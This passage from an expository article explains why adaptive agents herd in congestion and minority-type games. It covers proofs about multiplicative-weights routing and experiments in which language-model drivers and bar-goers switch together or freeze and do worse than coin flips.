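**Many agents respond to the same information in the same way.** The number of distinct strategies matters more here than the number of agents, and a thousand agents built from one language model might have only a few. The information need not be true. Cavagna and colleagues report that fluctuations stay the same when agents respond to an invented history, as long as they all receive the same one. Agents that respond at different times, or with enough randomness, may meet the other two conditions and still not switch together.

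## Learning algorithms that share a network

The Minority Game's agents choose among fixed strategy tables, which drivers and internet routers don't use. But learning algorithms that favour the faster route can produce the same feedback without them, and for some of these algorithms mathematicians have proved when it starts.

Most of the proofs concern congestion games, in which each agent picks a set of resources, such as the road segments that make up a route. Each resource has a cost that depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it picked. Costs usually rise with use, so agents prefer the emptier road, much as they prefer the emptier side in the Minority Game.

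If agents in a congestion game move one at a time, each to an option that is better for it, they always reach a Nash equilibrium. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, point out that this is no longer guaranteed when two or more agents move at once. For example, two drivers who both leave a shared road for an empty one will share that road too, and they may both switch back the next day.

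### The multiplicative-weights rule

Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule in which an agent keeps a probability for each option and lowers it more the more the option costs. With two routes that cost c₁ and c₂ today, an agent that took route 1 with probability x will take it tomorrow with probability

x′ = x(1 − ε)^c₁ / [x(1 − ε)^c₁ + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^c₂]

The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1. The agent needs to know the cost of both routes, including the one it didn't take, which a traffic report could supply.

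This rule is nearly the same as the thermal minority game's, but it uses total cost instead of points and 1/ln(1/(1 − ε)) instead of the temperature. Slow learning corresponds to a high temperature. The main difference is that these agents score the routes directly rather than scoring tables that pick a route.

### Two routes and two learning rates

Suppose thousands of drivers choose each day between two identical routes, and each route's travel time is 40 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. An even split gives everyone a 20-minute trip. On day 1, 60% take route 1, so route 1 takes 24 minutes and route 2 takes 16.

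With ε = 0.025, the eight-minute difference multiplies the odds of taking route 1 by 0.975⁸, or about 0.82, and its share falls to 55%. With ε = 0.18, it multiplies them by about 0.20, and the share falls to 23%. Applying the formula again gives the following shares for route 1:

| Day | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 23% |
| 3 | 53% | 95% |
| 4 | 51% | 2% |
| 5 | 51% | 97% |
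| 6 | 50% | 2% |

The slow learners settle, but the share of fast learners on each route ends up alternating between about 2% and 98%. Nearly all of them are on the crowded route every day, and their average trip takes 38.3 minutes. Each route is crowded only every other day and averages 20 minutes, so a driver who kept to one route would save an average of 18.3 minutes a day.

A population of coin-flippers would also average 20 minutes. The hypothetical, fixed-rule and coin-flip comparisons all give 18.3 minutes here, although they gave very different results in the Minority Game. They agree because one car among thousands barely changes a travel time, which removes the own-effect bias in hypothetical scores.

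Faster learning can help. In this example, a rate of 4.9% would bring the drivers to an almost even split in one day, but above about 9.5% they never settle.

### What happens as demand grows

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved the general result for a very large population whose costs rise in proportion to traffic. If the routes cost αNx and βN(1 − x), where N is total demand, the behaviour depends on two numbers:

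a = (α + β)N ln(1/(1 − ε)) and b = β/(α + β)

With identical routes, traffic settles from every mixed starting split if a is at most 8. Above 8, almost every starting split leads to a two-day cycle. With unequal routes, the equilibrium becomes unstable once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), where b is the share of traffic on route 1 at equilibrium. For a 70–30 split, this threshold is 9.5.

If the routes are unequal and a is large enough, the system is also chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. It has cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then separate. Traffic may still look regular from a typical start. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, note that a system can be chaotic in this sense even when almost all starting points lead to one regular cycle.

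Because a grows with N, a learning rate that works today can become too high when traffic increases. With four times as many drivers on the same roads, even the slow learners in the example would swing between about 40% and 60%.

Average flows hide the problem. Chotibut and colleagues proved that route 1's share averages exactly b over time, whether traffic settles, cycles or is chaotic. Total cost depends on the swings as well:

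average cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b))

For identical routes, this ratio approaches 2 as demand grows. This is the worst possible result, with everyone on one road, whereas the equilibrium would have been optimal. Piliouras and colleagues found that when travel time rises with the p-th power of traffic, the ratio approaches 2ᵖ, or 16 for a fourth power.

The effect can occur with only two agents. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that two agents choosing between two identical routes can fall into a two-round cycle, and that unequal routes can produce chaos. However, their example of a cycle uses an extreme learning rate of 0.99995.

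Agents evidently do not have to be identical to crowd together, as long as the same costs push them in the same direction. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) gave agents different learning rates and different starting probabilities. When the routes were unequal, fast enough learning still led to chaos, although average use still matched the equilibrium. They connect this to El Farol, where attendance averages 60 without settling there.

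### Regret and policy regret

Learning theorists would call the 18.3 minutes "regret". An agent's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed action, with everyone else's moves unchanged. This makes regret an awkward measure when the others would have moved differently.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret for such cases. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, which can depend on everything the agent has done so far. If the agent actually played X₁, X₂ and so on, and y is a fixed alternative, then

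regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

(For agents that randomise, these are expected values.) In the regret formula, the agent hypothetically plays y while the others still respond to what it actually did, whereas in policy regret they respond to y.

The two measures can differ as much as possible. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that gives the agent a loss of 1 in every later round if it opens with a certain action, and a loss of 0 otherwise. After the opening, all actions give the same loss, so regret is zero. But an agent that opened with the bad action would have lost nothing if it had played a different action throughout.

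A hypothetical score in the Minority Game leaves out even more than regret does:

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical score | The winning side | The agent's effect on the outcome and the others' later reactions |
| Regret | The others' moves | The others' later reactions |
| Policy regret | The others' rules for choosing | Neither |

In the first five-agent example, calculating regret would have subtracted a point from agent 1's second strategy instead of adding one. Policy regret would also include the following rounds, which every agent would have started with a different history and different scores. Agents that correct their scores for their own effect therefore account for their effect on the current round but not on later ones.

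For a single driver among thousands, regret and policy regret are practically equal, and the 18.3-minute saving is real, but all the drivers might not be able to make it at once. If they all moved to route 1 because it had averaged 20 minutes, the trip would take 40. Trips would take about 20 minutes if each driver chose a route by a single coin toss and then kept to it.

### How far slower learning helps

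The obvious remedy is to lower the learning rate. Palaiopanos and colleagues also studied a variant of multiplicative weights that multiplies each probability by 1 − εc instead of (1 − ε)^c. They proved that it converges in every congestion game at any constant rate that keeps 1 − εc positive. This condition rules out many fast learners. In the two-route example, where costs reach 40, ε must stay below 2.5%.

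Piliouras and colleagues object that a safe rate for ordinary multiplicative weights depends on total demand and on how steeply travel times rise with traffic, and a single driver knows neither. A rate that shrinks over time removes the need to know them, but its guarantees take effect slowly. With two options, the standard bound on average regret after T rounds is 2√(ln 2 / T) times the longest possible travel time. If the longest trip takes 40 minutes, the bound drops below one minute after about 4,400 days, or 12 years. Traffic may settle much sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. Chotibut and colleagues add that if demand grows at least as fast as the square root of time, it can cancel out a shrinking rate and keep the system chaotic forever.

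Discounting old payoffs may also help. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) shows that it can prevent chaos when agents choose between two routes and all learn the same way. This is a weaker result than showing that traffic settles.

An agent can also keep its learning rule and change its choice less often. Arora and colleagues have it repeat each action for a batch of rounds and then learn from the average loss. If the opponents react only to the last m rounds and the batches are suitably longer than m, policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3) when the agent has a few options, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can guarantee that regret per round will shrink towards zero against opponents with unlimited memory. Multiplicative-weights learners have unlimited memory, since their probabilities depend on every past loss.

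### Sending jobs to the emptiest server

Crowding can occur even when nobody learns. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models jobs that arrive at random and join the queue at one of many servers. The choice of server is based on a bulletin board of queue lengths that is accurate only when it is updated. With current information, joining the shortest queue works very well. In simulations of 100 servers at 90% load, even slightly old information made this strategy worse than picking a server at random.

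A rough calculation shows why. With time measured in average job lengths, 90 jobs arrive per unit. If the board updates every five units and ten servers have empty queues at one update, all 450 jobs that arrive before the next will go to those ten. Each receives about 45 jobs and can finish about five in that time, while the other 90 servers finish their queues and then sit idle. The board reported the empty queues correctly, but its report, like a hypothetical score, left out the effect of everyone acting on it.

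Mitzenmacher's remedy is to pick two servers at random for each job and send the job to the one with the shorter reported queue. Only 19% of jobs would then have one of the ten empty servers among their two choices, so each empty server would receive about nine jobs instead of 45. Picking three servers would raise that to about 12, which helps explain why three choices did worse than two over a wide range of delays. When the reports were very old, choosing a single server at random worked best.

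Two other changes reduced the herding. One was to give jobs reports of different ages, so that jobs arriving together no longer relied on the same information. The other was to count each new job on the board as soon as it chose a server. TranSend, a real system, had rapid swings in queue lengths until its designers made essentially this second change.

### Reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents learn from rewards, often only those for the actions they took. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports mixed results for these agents in the Minority Game. Early studies claimed that such learning suppressed herding, but large fluctuations remained. A later study combined agents that used Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with agents that used fixed strategies, and found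 that a particular mixture allocated resources best.

Instability can be useful when the equilibrium is bad. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) studied a road network with a shortcut. At equilibrium, everyone takes the shortcut and each trip takes 2 units of time, compared with 1.5 if drivers split evenly between the two other routes. Q-learners that learned quickly from their own trips and slowly from information about the other routes repeatedly moved quickly towards the even split and then drifted back, and their trips took less time on average than at equilibrium.

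That result is weaker than it sounds, because a large population choosing uniformly among the three routes would average about 1.56. Designers who each tuned their own agent would lose most or all of the shared gain, because an individual agent did better by learning more slowly from its own trips.

Learning agents can also hinder one another without crowding. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes. A single learning vehicle soon found the best route, but with as few as four learning vehicles, some algorithms did about as well as random choice. With ten, several algorithms had still not found the best route after 8,000 simulated days. Crowding cannot explain this failure, because the best outcome in this network is for all 22 drivers to take the same route.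 A more likely cause is that each vehicle was learning while the others kept changing their behaviour.

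## Language-model agents choosing between two roads

Mathematicians can prove when learning algorithms settle because the algorithms follow a formula, but language-model agents read a description of their situation and write an answer, so researchers need experiments to learn how they respond to yesterday's traffic. In their two-road study, Ezaki and colleagues found two ways for such agents to waste almost the same amount of time, only the first of which resembles the illusion of control. Nearly all of the agents changed roads every day when they had no traffic report, so they met again on the other road. When they were given a tip and a warning, nearly all of them stayed on the crowded road.

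### The game and the four broadcasts

Fifty agents commute every day on one of two identical roads. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, which comes to 60 minutes with half of them on it and 100 with all of them. Each agent's daily choice was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched off. The calls had no memory, so an agent knew only what was in its prompt:

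- the rules, with travel times for a nearly empty, a half-full and a crowded road
- a sentence about how much this driver minds slow traffic
- the road it took and its travel time on each of the last five days
- the day's traffic broadcast
- a request to think about expected travel times, including how the other 49 drivers might react to the same information

Agents could not communicate or see one another's choices. The broadcast came in four versions:

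- **No report:** there was no traffic news that day.
- **Numerical report:** yesterday's travel times on both roads.
- **Tip:** the name of the road that was less crowded yesterday, described as currently less crowded.
- **Tip plus warning:** the same tip, followed by a sentence saying that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so the road might become congested.

Each version had ten runs of 60 days, all starting from a random split. The results below cover days 6 to 60.

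If p is the share of drivers on one road, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The average trip takes 60 minutes when drivers split evenly between the two roads, 66 minutes when they split 35–15 and 97 minutes when they split 49–1. Fifty drivers who each chose a road by tossing a fair coin would average 60.8 minutes, because chance makes most splits slightly uneven.

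| Broadcast | Mean travel time (minutes) | Agents changing roads each day | Agents choosing yesterday's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Numerical report | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip plus warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |
| Coin flips, for comparison | 60.8 | 50% | 50% |

None of the four populations did better than coin flips. The last column explains most of the differences. If f is the share of agents choosing yesterday's emptier road, then p is either f or 1 − f, and the average over many days is

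60 + 160[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term is the time lost to a steady tendency to choose or avoid yesterday's emptier road, and the second is the time lost to day-to-day variation in that tendency. Without a report, the steady tendency accounts for almost all of the 34 extra minutes. Shares of 96% and 4% are equally far from one half, so the first and last populations lose about the same amount of time even though they behave in opposite ways.

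### Switching together without a report

One run shows how the daily switching began. The random start put 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other, and the next day the numbers reversed. That day, the busier road took about 66 minutes and the other about 54. All 29 agents on the busier road then left it, while 19 of the 21 on the other road stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. From then on, almost everyone switched every day.

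This is synchronised switching, in which most agents leave one option for the other at the same time, so the crowding moves with them. It did not require a public report. Each agent saw only its own travel times, but nearly all had just had the same slow trip and responded to it in the same way.

For comparison, Ezaki and colleagues tested a simple learning algorithm on the same roads. Each agent keeps an estimate of each road's travel time and favours the faster road, using the same kind of exponential rule as the thermal minority game, with a temperature of about ten minutes. Without a report, these agents stayed near balance and averaged 61.0 minutes. With the numerical report, they swung between the roads and averaged 91. The report had the opposite effect on the GPT agents, whose average fell from 96 minutes to 71.

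A rough calculation from the algorithm's settings shows why the report made it unstable. Near an even split, if agents believe one road is a minute slower, enough of them avoid it to make the other road four minutes slower. With the report, every agent moves its estimates for both roads at least halfway towards the actual times. The one-minute gap in their estimates becomes almost two minutes the other way, and the swings grow. Without the report, an agent updates only its estimate for the road it drove on, and only by 30%, so the average gap shrinks to about a quarter of a minute.

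The GPT agents did not respond this gradually. In the run described above, every agent on the slower road switched after a difference of 13 minutes, whereas the learning algorithm would have moved only some of them. In terms of the thermal game, the GPT agents behaved as if their temperature were close to zero.

### What one agent could gain by not following the crowd

Ezaki and colleagues did not test an agent that ignored recent results while the others kept switching, but their travel-time formula is enough to calculate what would happen to it. Suppose that 49 agents move together from one road to the other every day, which is close to the typical run without a report. The 50th agent could do one of three things:

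- If it also takes yesterday's faster road, it is always with the crowd, and its trip takes 100 minutes.
- If it never switches, it has the crowd with it one day and the road to itself the next. Its trips alternate between 100 and 21.6 minutes and average 60.8.
- If it always takes yesterday's slower road, it arrives just after the crowd has left. Every trip takes 21.6 minutes.

Never switching would save this agent about 39 minutes a day. The fixed-rule comparison for the Minority Game gives the same result, but the effect is much larger here. Switching also does worse here in the hypothetical and coin-flip comparisons, by 35 to 40 minutes.

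The third rule corresponds to playing the strategy that has recently done worst, which Satinover and Sornette found to work for up to about 15% of the population. If five of the 50 agents on the two roads followed this rule, they would average 28 minutes and the other 45 would average 92. The overall average would fall from about 97 minutes to 86, and the other 45 would also have slightly shorter trips.

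The runs contained agents in nearly this position. In one run, the split stayed close to 49 to 1 and 99.9% of all choices were switches, so the agent on the emptier road must have switched too, each time moving to the road the crowd was leaving. One agent, or perhaps a few in turn, must have averaged about 22 minutes while the rest averaged about 98.

These lucky agents also cast doubt on the explanation that agents follow recent success, because they had a fast trip every day and still changed roads. The third day of the run described earlier fits that explanation well, since the agents on the slower road moved and most of the others stayed. Later, some agents may have continued the alternating pattern in their five-day history. For agents in the crowd, both explanations predict the same behaviour, because every road they tried was slow.

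### When the crowd stays put

Taking yesterday's slower road works only if few agents do it. The crowded road is the slower one, so if nearly everyone picks yesterday's slower road, the crowd stays where it was. This happened when the broadcast included the warning. About 96% of the agents used the same road, and they stayed on it when Ezaki and colleagues extended all ten runs to day 100.

When 47 agents are on the crowded road and three are on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4. Yet agents seldom switched. In groups of 20, they changed roads after only 3% of their slow days. In every recorded case, those that reached the emptier road returned to the crowded one the next day.

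The two populations have nearly the same average travel time, but an individual agent would need opposite rules to escape:

| What one agent does | Travel time if the crowd switches daily (49 others) | Travel time if the crowd stays put (47 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes yesterday's faster road | 100 | 26 |
| Takes yesterday's slower road | 22 | 95 |
| Keeps to one road | 61 | 95 or 26, depending on the road |

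In the warning result, agents lost time because they did not act on their recent results. An ordinary optimising agent would have done very well among them, so the result is not a case of the illusion of control. It more closely resembles a Minority Game made up almost entirely of contrarians, which also favours the few ordinary agents.

The agents' stated reasons fit this reading. In the run that the team coded, 89% of the reasons given under the warning mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons do not prove how the model reached its choice, but they suggest that agents avoided the empty road because they expected everyone else to take it. Satinover and Sornette had pointed out that thinking one step ahead like this wins only if the other players are still optimising in the ordinary way, but the GPT agents all seem to have thought one step ahead and no further.

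A rule that would save one agent 69 minutes would not have saved all 50 agents that much if they had all followed it. In five further runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the numerical report on day 31. That day, 96–100% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, and the average trip still took 94–100 minutes. As the agents continued to act on recent results, the swings became smaller, and the average trip fell to 67–74 minutes over days 36 to 50.

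In the opposite experiment, the team replaced the numerical report with the tip and warning. No agent took the recommended road on the first day, and they all needed 100 minutes.

Two other changes to the broadcast show that the effect of recent results depends on how agents already lean:

- **Adding yesterday's travel times.** Added to the tip alone, the numbers made agents follow it more often (82% instead of 54%), and the average rose from 64 minutes to 80. Added to the tip and warning, they also made agents follow it slightly more often, but this time the average fell from 95 minutes to 86.
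- **Warning only some of the agents.** When 12 of 50 agents received the tip and warning and the rest received the numerical report, the average was about 64 minutes, better than when all 50 received either message. The warned minority avoided the road that most of the others favoured, much as a small group of contrarians does in the Minority Game.

The exact wording had a smaller effect. Stronger wording pushed the average to almost 100 minutes. Of two paraphrases, one gave the same result as the original and the other gave an average of 83 minutes, with a quarter of the agents changing roads each day.

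### Other models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues call a run frozen if one road carries at least 75% of the agents on average, no more than 20% change roads per day, and the same road has the majority for at least ten days in a row. They repeated the tip and the tip plus warning with other models and settings, using five runs of each:

| Model | Mean time with tip | Mean time with tip plus warning | Choosing yesterday's emptier road (tip, then tip plus warning) | Frozen runs (tip, then tip plus warning) |
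|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56%, 4% | 0, 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69%, 26% | 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58%, 21% | 0, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 35%, 19% | 0, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 | 5%, 7% | 5, 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26%, 13% | 0, 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24%, 13% | 0, 0 |

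In every row but one, the warning made agents less likely to take yesterday's emptier road. The exception is GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, at its default setting of medium reasoning. It froze under the tip alone, so the warning could change little. Luna's agents apparently considered how other drivers would react without being warned. In one coded run with only the tip, 88% of their reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4-mini.

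More reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut GPT-5.4-mini's average under the warning from more than 90 minutes to 70–75, but turned Luna's moderate losses into large ones. Claude and Gemini lost a good deal of time even without the warning, because only about a quarter of their agents followed the tip.

The conditions without advice are more relevant to the illusion of control, but they provide less evidence because Claude and Gemini had only two runs each. Without a report, these four runs averaged 73 minutes, and 84% of agents changed roads each day. With the numerical report, they averaged 83 minutes, and 92% changed roads. Agents using both models therefore tended to switch together, though less completely than those using GPT-5.4-mini, and the report worsened their results, as it did for the learning algorithm.

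The team did not run the no-report condition with reasoning switched on or with GPT-6 Luna, so the study cannot show whether reasoning prevents synchronised switching. In another experiment, however, Ezaki and colleagues saw Luna agents switch together between two servers.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, who played for 40 days in twelve groups of 20. The six groups that received the numerical report averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that received the tip plus warning averaged 61.8. This is about the same as 20 people choosing by coin flip, who would average 62.0. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the report and 96 with the tip plus warning.

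Some participants nearly always took the road that had been emptier the day before, and others nearly always avoided it. These habits persisted from the first half of the game to the second, so the participants were not simply choosing at random. Of the 119 people who answered the questionnaire after playing with the warning, 47 said they usually took the other road because they expected others to switch, and 38 said they took the road that looked faster. People anticipated one another too, but they did not all reach the same conclusion, whereas 98 of the 100 GPT agents avoided the recommended road on more than 90% of days.

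The groups of people plausibly stayed balanced because their members differed from one another, though the experiment did not isolate this cause. People also earned a bonus for short trips, had limited time to choose and received different instructions.

In a second experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents. All 24 groups had 20 members and received the tip plus warning:

| GPT agents in the group | People's mean time | Agents' mean time | Group's mean time |
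|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With 15 agents on one road, the best the five people could do was take the other, which would give them 40-minute trips and the agents 80-minute trips. People in these groups came close to that, taking the road that had been emptier the day before 62% of the time in the first few days and 95% in the last ten.

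The people in the mixed groups seem to have learned this from their own trips. They changed roads after about 73% of slow days and 22% of fast ones. They had little idea how many agents they were playing with, since their average guess of the agents' share was between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. Following recent success worked for them because the agents did not respond to it.

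The group averages hide who paid for the crowding. At 71 minutes, a group with 15 agents looks far better than one made up only of agents, but its agents still spent almost twice as long on the road as its people. If each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have borne that cost. (The team filled the groups that needed the most people first, so the number of agents was partly tied to when people signed up. The imbalance nonetheless rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups.)

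### How much depends on the prompt

The study's most serious limit is that every prompt told agents to consider how other drivers might react. This instruction probably encouraged the avoidance under the warning, which depends on anticipating others. People were not given this instruction, which may partly explain why they and the agents behaved differently. Its effect on the no-report runs is harder to guess, because an agent that expected everyone to leave the slow road should have stayed on it, but almost none stayed.

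Agents with other instructions have also produced large swings. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents chose between two equal routes for 40 rounds. The instructions, adapted from an experiment with people, told each agent to maximise its own payoff. When agents received the full transcript of earlier rounds, on average only about 15% of them took the less crowded route. When they received a compact summary of the same history, about 40% did, close to the 41% expected from coin flips.

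When agents had full transcripts, each route still averaged about nine agents, so traffic looked balanced over the long run, like attendance at El Farol. After reading the agents' answers, Goodyear and colleagues suspected that those with full transcripts often reacted only to the previous round. Agents also switched routes more often when they saw everyone's choices than when they saw only their own.

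The form of the information can matter as much as its content. In a different task, agents on a circle moved after reading a description of where the others were. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Claude agents did the reverse in one setting.

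Some prompts prevent the swings. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) gave language-model commuters a memory of past trips and a tendency to stick with their current route. Although all of them began on the same road, traffic settled near equilibrium within 20 simulated days. A small bonus for the current strategy had a similar effect in the Minority Game.

Limiting the size of each adjustment can also help. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025), a single DeepSeek-V3.1 agent set the route shares for a whole group of travellers. When the model chose the new shares itself, traffic was still fluctuating strongly after 50 days in five of six tests. When it only named the routes that should get more traffic, and a formula shifted the shares by steps that shrank over time, traffic came close to equilibrium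 after about ten days on all three road networks. Repeated large corrections by the one agent representing a group were enough to keep traffic fluctuating, even without many agents separately making the same choice.

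## Language-model agents competing for a limited resource

Every agent had to take one of the two roads, so a lopsided split slowed the group as a whole. Agents that share a battery or a radio channel can also choose not to use it, and researchers who study them usually count how often demand exceeds capacity. Two studies from George Washington University did this in El Farol games and found that language-model agents often cause more overloads than random choice would. Overloads matter to whoever runs the resource, but they do not show that the agents earned less. The clearest evidence on earnings comes from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), in which ten agents earned less than 40% of what they would have earned by flipping coins.

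### More overloads with larger models

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson put three or four agents into a game with capacity for one or two. Going earns +1 if attendance is within capacity and −1 otherwise. Staying away earns the opposite. The agents knew the number of players and the capacity, saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds, and were told to win as often as possible.

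With four agents and capacity for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8%. Four agents choosing by coin flip would overload it in 31.25%.

The comparison of model sizes is weak because group size, capacity, personality prompts and the source of randomness also varied across the 43 runs, and some runs randomly reversed 15% of the agents' choices. Mori and Johnson warn that these differences may explain part of the gap, and they give no confidence intervals. Newer models have since replaced all six.

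Personality prompts mattered at least as much as model size. When three agents using larger models competed for a resource with capacity for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds. That is about the same rate as if each agent had tried to use the resource at random with probability one third, which makes average demand equal capacity. The overload rate was 70% for agents told to be contrarian, 81% for agents told that patterns repeat, and 89% for optimistic agents.

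The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the study. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to attend, so the average agent must have been part of an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet when Mori and Johnson grouped agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 from their four-agent runs with larger models fell into a cluster of 42 agents that averaged only 21%. Even if the other 23 agents in that cluster were never part of an overload, those 19 would average at most 46%. The 72.5% may come from a different set of runs.

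### Why overload is not payoff

The payoff rule shows how loosely overloads and earnings are connected. With four agents and capacity for two, the possible results are these:

| Agents going | Overload | Winners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | No | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | No | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | −1 |

Coin-flippers average −0.375. A group that overloads the resource in 72.5% of rounds could average anywhere from −1 to −0.36. It reaches −0.36 if three agents go in every overloaded round and two go in all the others. The smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, so their average could be anywhere from −1 to −0.27. Both groups may have earned slightly more than coin-flippers or far less.

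Now suppose that the four agents alternate between all going and all staying away. They overload the resource in 50% of rounds, less often than either group of models, but every agent loses every round. Counting only overloads would therefore make synchronised switching look like an improvement, even though it is the pattern most likely to make adapting backfire.

Fewer overloads can also mean lower payoffs. If three agents share capacity for one and each goes with probability one third, they cause overloads in 26% of rounds and their average payoff is −0.56. If they flip fair coins instead, they cause overloads in 50% of rounds and their average payoff is −0.50. Mori and Johnson point out this conflict in an appendix. They chose the capacity-matching probability for safety, which is reasonable for a power supply, where agents earn nothing by staying away from an overload. This choice leaves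 open whether adapting lowers an agent's own payoff.

### Too eager to go

The overload rates give some evidence about the cause. If all agents reacted to the previous round, each overload would send them away and each quiet round would bring them back, so about half of the rounds would be overloaded. The optimists' overload rate was 89%, which suggests that they had a steady preference for going instead.

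The agents' choices were also barely correlated. Mori and Johnson report a diversity measure that equals 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. It was between 2.88 and 2.98 in the four groups with a shared personality, which implies a typical correlation of at most 0.14 between two agents. They caution that the measure is not very informative for groups in which nearly every agent goes nearly every time. Still, agents that switched together would have scored much lower.

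Three agents that each independently went 80% of the time would have almost the same overload rate as the optimists and would average −0.68. If one of them always stayed away, it would average +0.28, because the other two would usually both go. An agent that followed recent success would soon discover this, since staying away would have won most recent rounds. The optimists probably lost points by ignoring recent results, as the agents on the crowded road did after the warning.

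Even the agents that were told patterns repeat seem not to have acted on the pattern they saw. After so many crowded rounds, they should have expected another crowded round and stayed away.

### Very small models that learn

Johnson changed how agents adapt, using seven agents built on models with 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2. These agents do not reason about the game. Each model reads recent attendance as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. A program that knows the capacity turns this prediction into a probability q that there will be room. The agent then goes with probability

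pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is its disposition. If the model sees an 80% chance of room, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and goes 80% of the time, while one with p = 0 opposes it and goes 20% of the time. Learning changes only p, in small random steps, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

The study compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin-flippers that go with probability capacity ÷ population | No |
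| 2 | Identical models | Yes |
| 3 | Different models, with every agent following its forecast | No |
| 4 | Different models | Yes |
| 5 | Different models, with agents also forming groups of similar disposition | Yes |

When capacity was below about half the population, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners caused the most. Levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads when capacity was above about 60% of the population. The results also crossed over near half the population with 11 and 15 agents.

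Johnson explains the crossover by the size of the groups that form. At level 5, the seven agents typically split into three that follow their forecasts, three that oppose them and one on its own. A group of three is too large when the resource has room for one or two, but fits easily when it has room for five. Learning helped when capacity was ample partly because only three or four of the seven agents tended to use the resource, leaving some capacity unused.

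Payoffs give a different ranking from overloads. Johnson uses the same payoff rule as the earlier study, so one can calculate what random agents would earn when there is room for only one of the seven:

| Population | Rounds overloaded | Rounds won by the average agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers going with probability 1/7 (level 1) | 26% | 23% |
| Coin-flippers going with probability 0.4 | 84% | 48% |
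| Coin-flippers going with probability 0.5 | 94% | 45% |
| Level 5 agents | 91.5% | At least 36%, if three are followers |

Followers at level 5 won 84.2% of their rounds, mostly by staying away while others overloaded the resource. If three of the seven agents were followers, the average agent won at least 36% of rounds, even if the other four never won. The most sophisticated agents therefore earned more points than the level 1 coin-flippers, although they caused overloads more than three times as often. Because 36% is only a lower bound, they may or may not have earned more than agents tossing fair coins.

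The study doesn't isolate the effect of learning either. Agents learn at level 4 but not at level 3, and their starting dispositions also change, from all following their forecasts to an even spread between following and opposing them. That spread alone could explain some of the difference in overloads.

### Ten agents that earned less than coin-flippers

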